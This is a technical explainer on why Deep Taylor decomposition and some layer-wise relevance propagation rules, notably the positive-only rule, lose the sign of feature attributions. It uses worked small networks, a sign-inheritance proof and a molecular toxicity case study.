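# Why Deep Taylor decomposition and some layer-wise relevance propagation rules lose the sign of feature attributions

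## Signed attributions and the rules of relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining single outputs of a neural network. A network trained on photographs turns the pixels of an image into a score for a class such as "cat". LRP takes that score and divides it among the pixels, working backwards through the layers, so that each pixel ends up with a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method. Deep Taylor decomposition followed in the same year: Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived rules of this kind from the first-order Taylor expansion, the straight-line approximation of a function around a chosen point. (The journal version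 dates from 2017.)

Some of these rules, including the one that Deep Taylor decomposition yields for the most common type of network, give every pixel's share the same sign. The resulting map can show which pixels mattered, but not whether each one raised or lowered the score.

### Attribution, sign, baseline and sensitivity

An attribution is a number that represents how much an input feature contributed to one output of the network. For an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and an output $f(x)$, an attribution method returns one attribution per feature, $R_1, \dots, R_d$. In a classifier, $f(x)$ is usually the score of a single class.

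The sign of an attribution is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In Bach and colleagues' statement of the problem, a positive $R_i$ is evidence for the presence of what the classifier detects, and a negative one is evidence against it. Samek, Arras and colleagues also ask for a meaningful sign in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, and give the example of a classifier that separates urban scenes from all others. Buildings, cars and pedestrians should get positive numbers, and trees and wild animals should get negative ones. Without negative numbers, the trees along a city street either disappear from the map or look like evidence for "urban".

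A feature raises or lowers the output relative to a baseline $x'$, the input against which a method measures contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices, which include an all-zero input, the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. Most additive methods try to divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features. The choice of baseline can change the sign of a feature's contribution. If $f(x) = 2x$ and $x = 3$, the feature contributes $+6$ against a baseline of 0 and $-4$ against a baseline of 5.

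Zero is the common baseline for neural networks, and Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that LRP can be read as using it implicitly. They call this choice reasonable but arbitrary. For example, a black pixel may stand for a missing pixel or may actually be black.

Sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes, which is the derivative for one feature and the gradient for all of them. In a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the sensitivity to feature $i$ is $w_i$, while its attribution against a zero baseline is $w_i x_i$. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments that grow to a capital of $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. With 100,000 dollars in $x_1$ and 1,000 in $x_2$, the sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, but the contributions are 105,000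 and 10,000 dollars. An additional dollar would therefore earn more in $x_2$, even though most of the capital came from $x_1$.

A feature's sensitivity and attribution can differ in sign as well as size. For example, a feature with weight 2 and value $-3$ has a positive sensitivity but an attribution of $-6$. Bach and colleagues rejected plain gradients as explanations partly because the derivative at $x$ is not directly related to $f(x)$, the value to be explained.

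### How relevance moves backwards

LRP uses the contributions each neuron received from the layer below. If neuron $i$ has activation $x_i$ and its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer has weight $w_{ij}$, it contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$. The total input to neuron $j$ is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is a constant bias. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, neuron $j$ outputs $x_j = \max(0, z_j)$, so positive totals pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero.

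The relevance of the output neuron is the output value itself, $f(x)$. From there LRP moves down one layer at a time. It splits the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron into messages $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ to the neurons that fed it, and each lower neuron adds up the messages that reach it:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}, \qquad \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j.$$

The equation on the right is the conservation condition. If it holds at every neuron, the relevances in each layer, down to the input features, add up to $f(x)$.

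Conservation does not determine how relevance is divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues showed this with a deliberately poor rule for a linear classifier, which divides the output in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions. The relevances still sum to $f(x)$, but every feature's relevance has the same sign as $f(x)$, which they judged unrealistic for many classification problems. The rule they preferred reverses the sign of a message whenever a neuron's contribution has the opposite sign to the total. They chose not to require this reversal, so a rule that never reverses a sign still counts as LRP.

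A network small enough to work through by hand makes the differences between the rules visible. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, -x_1 + 3x_2), \quad f = h_1 - h_2.$$

For $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the hidden neurons take the values 3 and 1, and the output is 2. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output to $-3$, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it to 4. A signed explanation should therefore show that $x_1$ raised the output and $x_2$ lowered it.

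### The propagation rules

**The z-rule** divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

It is also called LRP-z, LRP-0 and, in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), the simple rule. In the small network, $h_1$ contributes $+3$ to the output of 2 and $h_2$ contributes $-1$, and these contributions become their relevances. The relevance of $+3$ at $h_1$ then splits into $+4$ for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$. At $h_2$ the contributions were $-2$ from $x_1$ and $+3$ from $x_2$, but the negative relevance there reverses their signs, so $x_1$ gets $+2$ and $x_2$ gets $-3$. ($x_1$ raised the output by lowering $h_2$, which makes a negative contribution to it.) The totals are $+6$ for $x_1$ and $-4$ for $x_2$.

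**The ε-rule** deals with a numerical weakness of the z-rule. Large positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which leaves a tiny $z_j$ in the denominator and lets the relevances grow without limit. The ε-rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

The price is that the constant absorbs some relevance at every neuron, and with a very large ε it absorbs everything.

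**The αβ-rule** avoids the cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately. With $z_{ij}^+$ for the positive part of a contribution and $z_{ij}^-$ for the negative part,

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0.$$

The sign of β depends on which paper's notation is used. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the variant that *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) labels LRP-α2β1 has $\beta = -1$ in the original notation. Both fractions in the rule are positive, because each negative contribution is divided by a negative sum. With $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ in the original notation, an example that the 2015 paper uses to illustrate conservation, an input that inhibits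 a relevant neuron therefore receives positive relevance. Such an input receives negative relevance only when α is above 1, which makes the original β negative.

**The positive-only rule** is the case $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, also called the z⁺ rule or LRP-α1β0:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\, R_j.$$

Inputs that lowered neuron $j$'s activation receive no relevance from it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that LRP-α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, an image classifier, but LRP-α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. LRP-α1β0 also has a theoretical justification, since Deep Taylor decomposition leads to this rule when the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that the Deep Taylor derivation covers the αβ-rule only at $\alpha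 = 1$, $\beta = 0$.

**The γ-rule** is a compromise. It keeps the negative contributions but enlarges the positive weights $w_{ij}^+$ by a factor $1 + \gamma$. In the notation used here, the form in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) becomes, for non-negative activations and without biases,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j, \qquad \gamma \ge 0.$$

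The γ-rule is the same as the z-rule at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the positive-only rule as $\gamma$ grows without limit. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives $\gamma = 0.25$ as the common setting.

**The flat rule** ignores activations and weights altogether and spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{\sum_{i'} 1}\, R_j.$$

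The flat rule makes sense only in layers where each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the image. If every neuron connects to every input, the rule gives all inputs the same relevance score.

Applied to the small network, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Sum | Negative relevance possible when the output is positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
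| z-rule | 6 | −4 | 2 | yes |
| ε-rule (ε = 1, large for illustration) | 2.67 | −1.50 | 1.17 | yes |
| αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 10 | −8 | 2 | yes |
| γ-rule (γ = 0.25) | 4.24 | −2.24 | 2 | yes |
| positive-only rule | 2 | 0 | 2 | no |
| flat rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

The last column follows from the formulas. Under the positive-only rule and the flat rule, each message is $R_j$ times a factor that is never negative, so every nonzero feature attribution has the same sign as the output. The other four rules multiply by a negative factor wherever an input opposed the neuron above it.

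When the output is negative, the positive-only rule can even give a feature the wrong sign. Suppose someone explains $h_2 - h_1$ instead, which equals $-2$. Only $h_2$ contributed positively, so the rule assigns the whole $-2$ to $h_2$ and then to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ increased this output. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn that the αβ-rule assumes positive activations, which a class score may violate. They note that this can invert the sign of all the relevance in the layers below.

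### Composite LRP

Each step of LRP depends only on the relevance that arrives from the layer above, so a user can apply different rules in different layers, which is called composite LRP. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the usual setup for image classifiers. The dense layers near the output, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below, use the z-rule or the ε-rule with a small ε. The convolutional layers, in which each neuron covers a small patch, use the αβ-rule with α equal to 1 or 2. The layer next to the pixels often uses the flat rule, and *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) treats the versions with and without it as separate methods.

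The recipe addresses two complaints about using the same rule in every layer. In deep networks, the z-rule produces maps that look like noise because the gradients fluctuate wildly. The αβ-rule produces clean maps, but they hardly change with the class being explained.

There are variants. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* puts the γ-rule into the convolutional layers and the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule into the first of them. The $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule comes from the Deep Taylor paper and suits inputs with known limits, such as pixel values between $l_i$ and $h_i$. It measures each input from its lower limit where the weight is positive and from its upper limit where the weight is negative. With $w_{ij}^-$ for the negative part of a weight,

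$$q_{ij} = w_{ij}^+\,(x_i - l_i) + w_{ij}^-\,(x_i - h_i), \qquad R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

Neither term of $q_{ij}$ can be negative, so this rule too passes the sign on from above.

Whether a composite map is signed therefore depends on which layers can introduce negative relevance. In the small network, the z-rule at the output gives $h_1$ a relevance of $+3$ and $h_2$ a relevance of $-1$. The positive-only rule in the layer below then sends the $+3$ to $x_1$ and the $-1$ to $x_2$. Both signs are right and the sum is still 2, but this rule omits the $+2$ that $x_1$ received under the z-rule for inhibiting $h_2$ and the $-1$ that $x_2$ received for inhibiting $h_1$. With $\alpha = 1$ in its convolutional layers, composite LRP can pass negative relevance down from the dense layers but ignores inhibition within the convolutional layers.

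### Why the z-rule equals input×gradient in a ReLU network

Input×gradient is the attribution that multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

$$R_i = x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the ε-rule gives exactly these numbers when ε is negligible and the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs. They credit earlier proofs to Shrikumar and colleagues and to Kindermans and colleagues, both from 2016. The proof is short and works backwards from the output.

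At the output neuron the claim is trivial, since its relevance is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that the claim holds in some layer, so that $R_j = x_j\, \partial f / \partial x_j$ for every neuron $j$ there. The z-rule gives the layer below

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, x_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{x_j}{z_j}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

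For a ReLU neuron, the ratio $x_j / z_j$ equals the slope of the ReLU at $z_j$, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. Replacing the ratio with the slope turns the sum into the chain rule for $\partial f / \partial x_i$, so $R_i = x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$. The claim therefore holds at every layer down to the input. In the small network, the derivatives are 3 and $-4$, and multiplying them by the inputs 2 and 1 gives the $+6$ and $-4$ in the table.

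The proof requires $z_j$ to include the bias. The bias then takes a share of the relevance that no input receives, so the messages from neuron $j$ add up to $R_j (1 - b_j / z_j)$ rather than $R_j$. Leaving the bias out of the denominator, or giving its share to the inputs afterwards, restores conservation, but the ratio $x_j / z_j$ is then no longer 1 for an active neuron and the two methods give different attributions. Conservation and agreement between the methods hold together only in a network without biases. This is why Sarpong and Commey restrict the result to bias-free ReLU networks, whereas Ancona and colleagues, who keep biases in the denominator, allow them.

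The other condition concerns the activation function. For a general function $\sigma$, the ratio in the proof is $\sigma(z_j) / z_j$. If $\sigma(0) = 0$, as with the hyperbolic tangent, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z_j$, which is a sensible quantity but not the derivative at $z_j$. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero, so the magnitude of its ratio grows without bound as $z_j$ approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid activations, and they suspect that this growth is the cause.

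For a ReLU network, a test of input×gradient is therefore also a test of the z-rule applied at every layer, provided that the software handles biases as the proof does.

### The methods that LRP competes with

**Integrated Gradients** replaces the derivative at the input by its average along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\, dt.$$

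Its attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

**Occlusion** sets one feature (or one patch of an image) to the baseline value and records the drop in the output:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = x_i').$$

**DeepLIFT** works backwards like LRP but propagates the difference between each neuron's activation and its activation on a reference input.

**Deep SHAP** approximates Shapley values, a scheme from game theory that averages the effect of adding a feature over all orders in which the features could arrive. It does so by averaging DeepLIFT results over $K$ reference inputs $x^{(k)}$, where $m_i^{(k)}$ is the slope that DeepLIFT computes for feature $i$ against reference $k$:

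$$R_i \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_i^{(k)} \bigl(x_i - x_i^{(k)}\bigr).$$

On the small network, with zero as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $+6$ for $x_1$ and $-4$ for $x_2$, the same as the z-rule, because the gradient does not change along the line from zero to the input. Deep SHAP with zero as its only reference also gives these numbers, but the exact Shapley values are $+4.5$ and $-2.5$. Occlusion gives $+5$ and $-2$, which do not add up to the output of 2. The sizes are debatable, since each method measures something slightly different, but all of them give $x_1$ a positive number and $x_2$ a negative one.

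## Why Deep Taylor and the positive-only rule give every feature the same sign

When Bach and colleagues introduced their propagation rules, users had to choose among them mostly by trial and error. Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive the choice instead, so they first set requirements for a relevance map and then looked for rules that meet them. One requirement is that no feature receives a negative score, so the loss of sign is deliberate.

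### Conserved and non-negative

Montavon and colleagues start from a nonnegative function $f$ that measures how much of an object an image contains, where zero means the object is absent. They call a relevance map positive if no entry is below zero, and consistent if it also satisfies the conservation condition.

They justify positivity with images that don't contain the object. If $f(x) = 0$, a consistent map must be zero everywhere, while a map that only satisfies conservation could contain positive and negative relevance that cancels out. They also state that the requirement assumes a model with no contradictory evidence, in which no pixel can count against the object.

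For a classifier this is a strong assumption. If some feature lowers the output, the other contributions must add up to more than the output. The entries of a consistent map are non-negative and sum to $f(x)$, so none of them can exceed $f(x)$. A feature that contributed 4 to an output of 3 gets at most 3 under any rule that produces such a map. Positivity therefore distorts the sizes of the attributions as well as their signs.

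Consistency also doesn't guarantee a sensible map. Montavon and colleagues point out that a map can satisfy both conditions by spreading $f(x)$ evenly over all pixels or by giving all of it to the first pixel. They use consistency only as a check, and divide the relevance using a Taylor expansion.

### From a root point to the rule

A Taylor expansion needs a point to expand around. Montavon and colleagues use a root point $\tilde{x}$, where the function is zero. For a detector of buildings, they picture it as the same photograph with the building blurred out. The expansion is

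$$f(x) = \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon,$$

and each term of the sum is the relevance of one feature. The remainder $\varepsilon$ holds the higher-order terms, which the map leaves out. Finding a nearby root of a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so Deep Taylor decomposition expands one neuron at a time.

The derivation begins with a network that has one hidden layer and simply adds up its ReLU neurons:

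$$x_j = \max\Bigl(0,\, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Bigr), \qquad f = \sum_j x_j, \qquad b_j \le 0.$$

A sum of non-negative activations is zero only where all of them are zero. Expanding $f$ around that point gives each hidden neuron a relevance equal to its activation, $R_j = x_j$. Since $R_j$ is then a known function of the inputs, the next expansion can divide it among them.

Each neuron gets its own root point. To find it, one starts at the actual input and moves in some direction $v$ until the neuron switches off, which gives $\tilde{x}_i = x_i + t v_i$. The neuron reaches zero when $z_j + t \sum_i v_i w_{ij} = 0$. Solving for $t$ gives

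$$x_i - \tilde{x}_i = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, z_j.$$

As long as the neuron is active, its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $w_{ij}$, and $z_j$ equals $R_j$. The derivative times the distance is therefore the message

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

The result then depends on the direction $v$. If the inputs come from an earlier ReLU layer, they cannot be negative, so the network could never reach a root point with negative coordinates. Montavon and colleagues avoid such points by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights. They set $v_i = x_i$ where $w_{ij} > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ where $w_{ij} < 0$. If the shrinking inputs reached zero, only the inputs with negative weights and a non-positive bias would remain, and the neuron would be off. Shrinking them therefore leads to a root point without making any coordinate negative.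 With this direction, $v_i w_{ij}$ is the positive part of the contribution, $z_{ij}^+$, and the message is the same as in the positive-only rule.

The restriction to non-negative activations does not lead to this rule on its own. In their supplement, Montavon and colleagues derive the z-rule from the same formula by shrinking all the inputs together ($v_i = x_i$), and this path stays within the non-negative region too. The difference shows in a single neuron, $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ at $x = (2, 1)$, where its value is 3:

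| Direction of search | Root point | Message to $x_1$ | Message to $x_2$ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shrink all inputs, $v = (2, 1)$ | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | z-rule |
| shrink exciting inputs only, $v = (2, 0)$ | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 | positive-only rule |
| follow the weights, $v = (2, -1)$ | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 | w²-rule |

All three root points are non-negative, and each pair of messages sums to 3. Only the requirement that relevance be non-negative rules out the z-rule. Montavon and colleagues also prefer root points close to the actual input, and the positive-only rule's root point is never farther away than the z-rule's. But choosing by distance alone would lead to the w²-rule here, because its root point is the closest of the three and lies within the permitted region.

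The w²-rule gives $x_2$ a message of 0.6 even though $x_2$ inhibits the neuron. This is correct relative to the root point, where $x_2$ is 1.6, because lowering $x_2$ to its actual value of 1 reduces the inhibition and increases the activation. However, every neuron has a different root point, so adding up a feature's relevance from several neurons mixes several baselines. The choice of root points has also attracted criticism, but the loss of sign does not depend on that debate.

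### Input layers and deeper networks

The positive-only rule needs non-negative inputs, which the first layer of a network may not have. For inputs that can take any real value, Montavon and colleagues use the nearest root, which lies in the direction of the weights. The result is the w²-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j.$$

The fraction does not include the input's value, and squaring removes the sign of the weight. For the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule, the search moves exciting pixels towards their lower limit and inhibiting pixels towards their upper limit. An inhibiting pixel then gets positive relevance because it is darker than its upper limit. Montavon and colleagues added these terms to enforce positivity, and they prove in their supplement that both rules are consistent for the one-layer network.

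In a deeper network, the relevance of a middle neuron $k$ is no longer simply its activation. If the layer above used the positive-only rule, the relevance is

$$R_k = x_k \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+}{\sum_{k'} x_{k'} w_{k'l}^+}\, R_l.$$

Montavon and colleagues treat the factor after $x_k$ as a constant, on the grounds that it depends only weakly on the activations below. Relevance is then an activation times a non-negative constant, and the argument for a single neuron applies again. Under this approximation every layer except the first has to use the positive-only rule. (They also describe a version in which a small trained network predicts $R_k$, but its training makes it impractical for large models.)

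Montavon and colleagues applied the approximate version to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, using the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule in the first layer and the positive-only rule in all other layers, including the dense layers at the top. These networks have positive biases, which violate an assumption of the derivation. They treated each positive bias as an additional neuron that receives a share of the relevance, so the pixels' total relevance was less than the network's output, but no pixel received negative relevance.

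They also tested positivity on a smaller network that detected a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. They counted the pixels with negative relevance, with zero as the desired result. The αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ produced a lot of negative relevance on these images, and they listed negative relevance in the black areas among the artefacts of LRP. That description is fair for empty areas, but a test that counts every negative value as a failure cannot distinguish an artefact from a distractor that really lowered the score. They acknowledged that the LRP maps were sharper than their own and gave very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image.

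### Negative outputs

The derivation does not cover negative outputs, because it assumes a non-negative $f$ and sets the relevance of each hidden neuron equal to the output of a ReLU. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) report this problem in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, using a network that predicts a climate variable from a map of sea surface temperatures. The variable can be above or below its average, and Deep Taylor decomposition returned no attributions for a negative prediction. They conclude that the method suits only classification and regression with positive targets. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warned that even a class score may be negative.

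The positive-only rule can still be computed for the same negative prediction, and it returned attributions that were all zero or negative. It is therefore interchangeable with Deep Taylor decomposition only when the output is positive.

### The proof of sign inheritance

The positive-only rule, the flat rule, the w²-rule and the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule all have the form

$$R_i = \sum_j a_{ij} R_j, \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0.$$

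If every layer uses a rule of this form, then each input's relevance is $R_i = c_i\, f(x)$ with $c_i \ge 0$. The proof goes backwards from the output. The relevance of the output neuron is $f(x)$, so its $c$ is 1. Now suppose that $R_j = c_j f(x)$ with $c_j \ge 0$ for all neurons in some layer. The layer below then receives

$$R_i = \Bigl(\sum_j a_{ij}\, c_j\Bigr) f(x),$$

and the bracket contains only sums and products of non-negative numbers. The same holds at every layer down to the input. Each feature therefore gets either zero or a number with the sign of the output.

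Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the positive-only rule as a product of matrices without negative entries, one per layer, applied to the output. Every pixel's relevance therefore takes the sign of the output. When they replaced the weights of a classifier's last layer with random numbers, the whole map sometimes changed sign, because a new last layer can turn a positive output negative. To compare the maps fairly, they also had to check the inverted version of each one.

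For the positive-only rule in a network without biases, $c_i$ is the probability that a random walk starting at the output ends at feature $i$. The walk steps down one layer at a time, choosing among the neurons below in proportion to their positive contributions. The rule multiplies this probability by the output. Because a probability is never negative, the attribution can't show that a feature worked against the result.

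### A network where the rule marks the wrong feature

One might expect the positive-only rule to leave out the features that lowered the output and show the rest correctly. That would be a limited explanation but not a misleading one. The following network shows that the rule can do worse:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2), \quad y = 2h_1 - 3h_2.$$

For non-negative inputs, both ReLUs pass their totals on unchanged, so the network computes $y = 2(x_1 + x_2) - 3x_2 = 2x_1 - x_2$. At $x = (2, 1)$ the output is 3, and the true contributions relative to a zero baseline are $+4$ and $-1$. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and exact Shapley values all return these two numbers.

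The hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the values 3 and 1, and they contribute $+6$ and $-3$ to the output. The z-rule uses these contributions as the neurons' relevances. It divides the $+6$ of $h_1$ in the ratio 2 to 1, giving $+4$ to $x_1$ and $+2$ to $x_2$. It gives all of the $-3$ of $h_2$ to $x_2$, whose total is then $2 - 3 = -1$. The resulting attributions, $(+4, -1)$, are correct.

The positive-only rule ignores $h_2$ because its contribution to the output is negative. It gives the whole output of 3 to $h_1$, whose inputs then get $+2$ and $+1$. The feature $x_2$ lowered the output, but the rule gives it positive relevance.

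This happens because $x_2$ affects the output along two paths. The path through $h_1$ adds 2 to the output, and the path through $h_2$ subtracts 3. The sign of $x_2$'s contribution depends on their sum, but the positive-only rule drops the negative path before adding them. In the linear model $y = 2x_1 - x_2$, each feature has a single path, and the rule returns $(3, 0)$. The two models agree on every non-negative input, but the rule gives $x_2$ a score of 0 in the linear model and $+1$ in the other.

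Mamalakis and colleagues observed the same contrast at a larger scale. They knew the true contributions in their climate task, and in one example the positive-only rule marked the entire Atlantic as positive although it had lowered the output. When they applied the rule to a linear model, it returned only the features with positive contributions. They suspected that more complex models are more likely to mix the signs. The worked network supports this and shows that a single hidden layer with two neurons is enough to mix them.

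A feature gets exactly zero only if every path from it to the output includes a step without a positive contribution, which is unlikely in a wide network. The first hidden layer in the climate task had 512 neurons, and a feature gets positive relevance if it excites just one that has a positive path to the output. The reverse error also occurs, since a feature that raises the output only by suppressing an inhibitory neuron gets zero.

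The αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ keeps the negative path, giving $h_1$ a relevance of $+6$ and $h_2$ a relevance of $-3$. But neither hidden neuron receives a negative contribution, so in the layer below the rule multiplies everything by $\alpha = 2$ and subtracts nothing for $\beta$. The inputs therefore get relevances of $(+8, -2)$. The signs are right, but the total is 6 instead of 3, and each further layer without negative contributions would double it again.

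With the γ-rule, the result depends on the setting. In the output layer it enlarges the weight of 2 to $2(1+\gamma)$ and leaves the $-3$ as it is. In the hidden layer all the weights are positive, so enlarging them changes nothing. The two features receive

$$R_1 = \frac{4(1+\gamma)}{1 + 2\gamma}, \qquad R_2 = \frac{2\gamma - 1}{1 + 2\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0$ these are the correct $+4$ and $-1$. As $\gamma$ grows, $R_2$ rises towards the positive-only rule's $+1$, changing sign at $\gamma = 0.5$. The common setting of 0.25 gives $-1/3$, which has the right sign but a third of the right size. Whether this setting keeps the right sign depends on the weights, because the γ-rule loses the sign once $2(1+\gamma)$ exceeds the size of the negative weight. With $-2.4$ in place of $-3$, the threshold would be 0.2, and the common setting would mark $x_2$ as positive even though $x_2$ would still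 lower the output.

Negative outputs cause more trouble. At $x = (1, 3)$, the hidden neurons have the values 4 and 3, and the output is $8 - 9 = -1$. The true contributions are $+2$ and $-3$.

| Method | $x_1$ at (2, 1) | $x_2$ at (2, 1) | $x_1$ at (1, 3) | $x_2$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 4 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| z-rule | 4 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 8 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
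| γ-rule (γ = 0.25) | 3.33 | −0.33 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| positive-only rule | 2 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The positive-only rule again gives the whole output to $h_1$, although $h_1$ pushed the output up. Its relevance of $-1$ splits into $-1/4$ for $x_1$ and $-3/4$ for $x_2$. This time $x_1$ has the wrong sign. The sign for $x_2$ is right only by accident, because its negative relevance comes through $h_1$, the neuron through which $x_2$ raised the output.

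The γ-rule reverses both signs at this input because enlarging the positive weight changes the denominator from $-1$ to $+1$, while the output it distributes stays at $-1$. The αβ-rule also gets $x_1$ wrong. Of the rules in the table, only the z-rule is right at both inputs.

Flipping the signs of the last layer's weights partly fixes this problem for the positive-only rule. The rule then explains $-y$, which is $+1$ at this input, and gives the full relevance to $h_2$ and from there to $x_2$. This correctly identifies $x_2$ as the feature that made $y$ negative, but leaves out the $+2$ from $x_1$.

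### Where the network does its subtraction

Composite LRP can return negative relevance because its top layers use a signed rule. Whether the right features receive it depends on where the network combines positive and negative evidence.

In the worked network, the top layer is $y = 2h_1 - 3h_2$. The z-rule there gives $h_1$ a relevance of $+6$ and $h_2$ a relevance of $-3$, and the positive-only rule passes both on to the inputs without changing their signs. As a result, $x_1$ gets $+4$ and $x_2$ correctly gets $-1$.

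Now suppose that the same subtraction happens one layer lower, in a hidden neuron:

$$g = \max(0,\, 2h_1 - 3h_2), \qquad y = g.$$

At $x = (2, 1)$ the output is still 3, and the true contributions are still $+4$ and $-1$. The z-rule at the top passes the 3 to $g$. At $g$, the positive-only rule drops $h_2$ and produces the attributions $(+2, +1)$. The attribution of $x_2$ changes from $-1$ to $+1$, although the two networks compute the same function wherever the output is positive.

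So a negative number in a composite map means that some evidence against the class reached the layers with the signed rule. A positive number is harder to interpret, because a lower layer may have combined evidence for and against the class, and the map keeps only the evidence for it there. A user could extend the z-rule down to $g$, which restores the $-1$ in this example. But in a trained network, nobody knows in advance which layers subtract, and many probably do.

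### Toxic molecules

Webel, Kimber and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing cytotoxic substructures in molecules using deep learning*, used Deep Taylor decomposition to find the parts of molecules that make them toxic to cells. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 34,366 compounds, 4.65% of which had proved toxic in laboratory tests on two cell lines. The network's input is a fingerprint of 2,048 bits, each recording whether the molecule contains a particular small arrangement of atoms, and its output is the probability that the molecule is toxic.

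Webel and colleagues kept the network's biases from becoming positive, as the derivation requires. They applied the positive-only rule to the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that a molecule is toxic. The logit is positive only when $p$ is above 0.5, so they could not explain predictions for molecules below that level. But toxic compounds were rare in the data, and the best cutoff for classifying a molecule as toxic was 0.17. Their reported error rates imply that the model classified about 7,500 of the 30,929 molecules in the training and validation sets as toxic. Only 1,210 molecules were above 0.5, so roughly five out of six positive predictions had no explanation.

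Webel and colleagues averaged each bit's relevance over the 1,210 molecules and looked at the five bits with the highest averages. Among the test molecules they examined that had at least one of these bits, 69% of the model's predictions of toxicity were correct. Four of the five bits occurred together in five test molecules, four of which had proved toxic in the laboratory. The structure these molecules share resembles demecolcine, a chemotherapy drug that kills cells. The method can therefore point to plausible toxic substructures, at least where the signal is strong.

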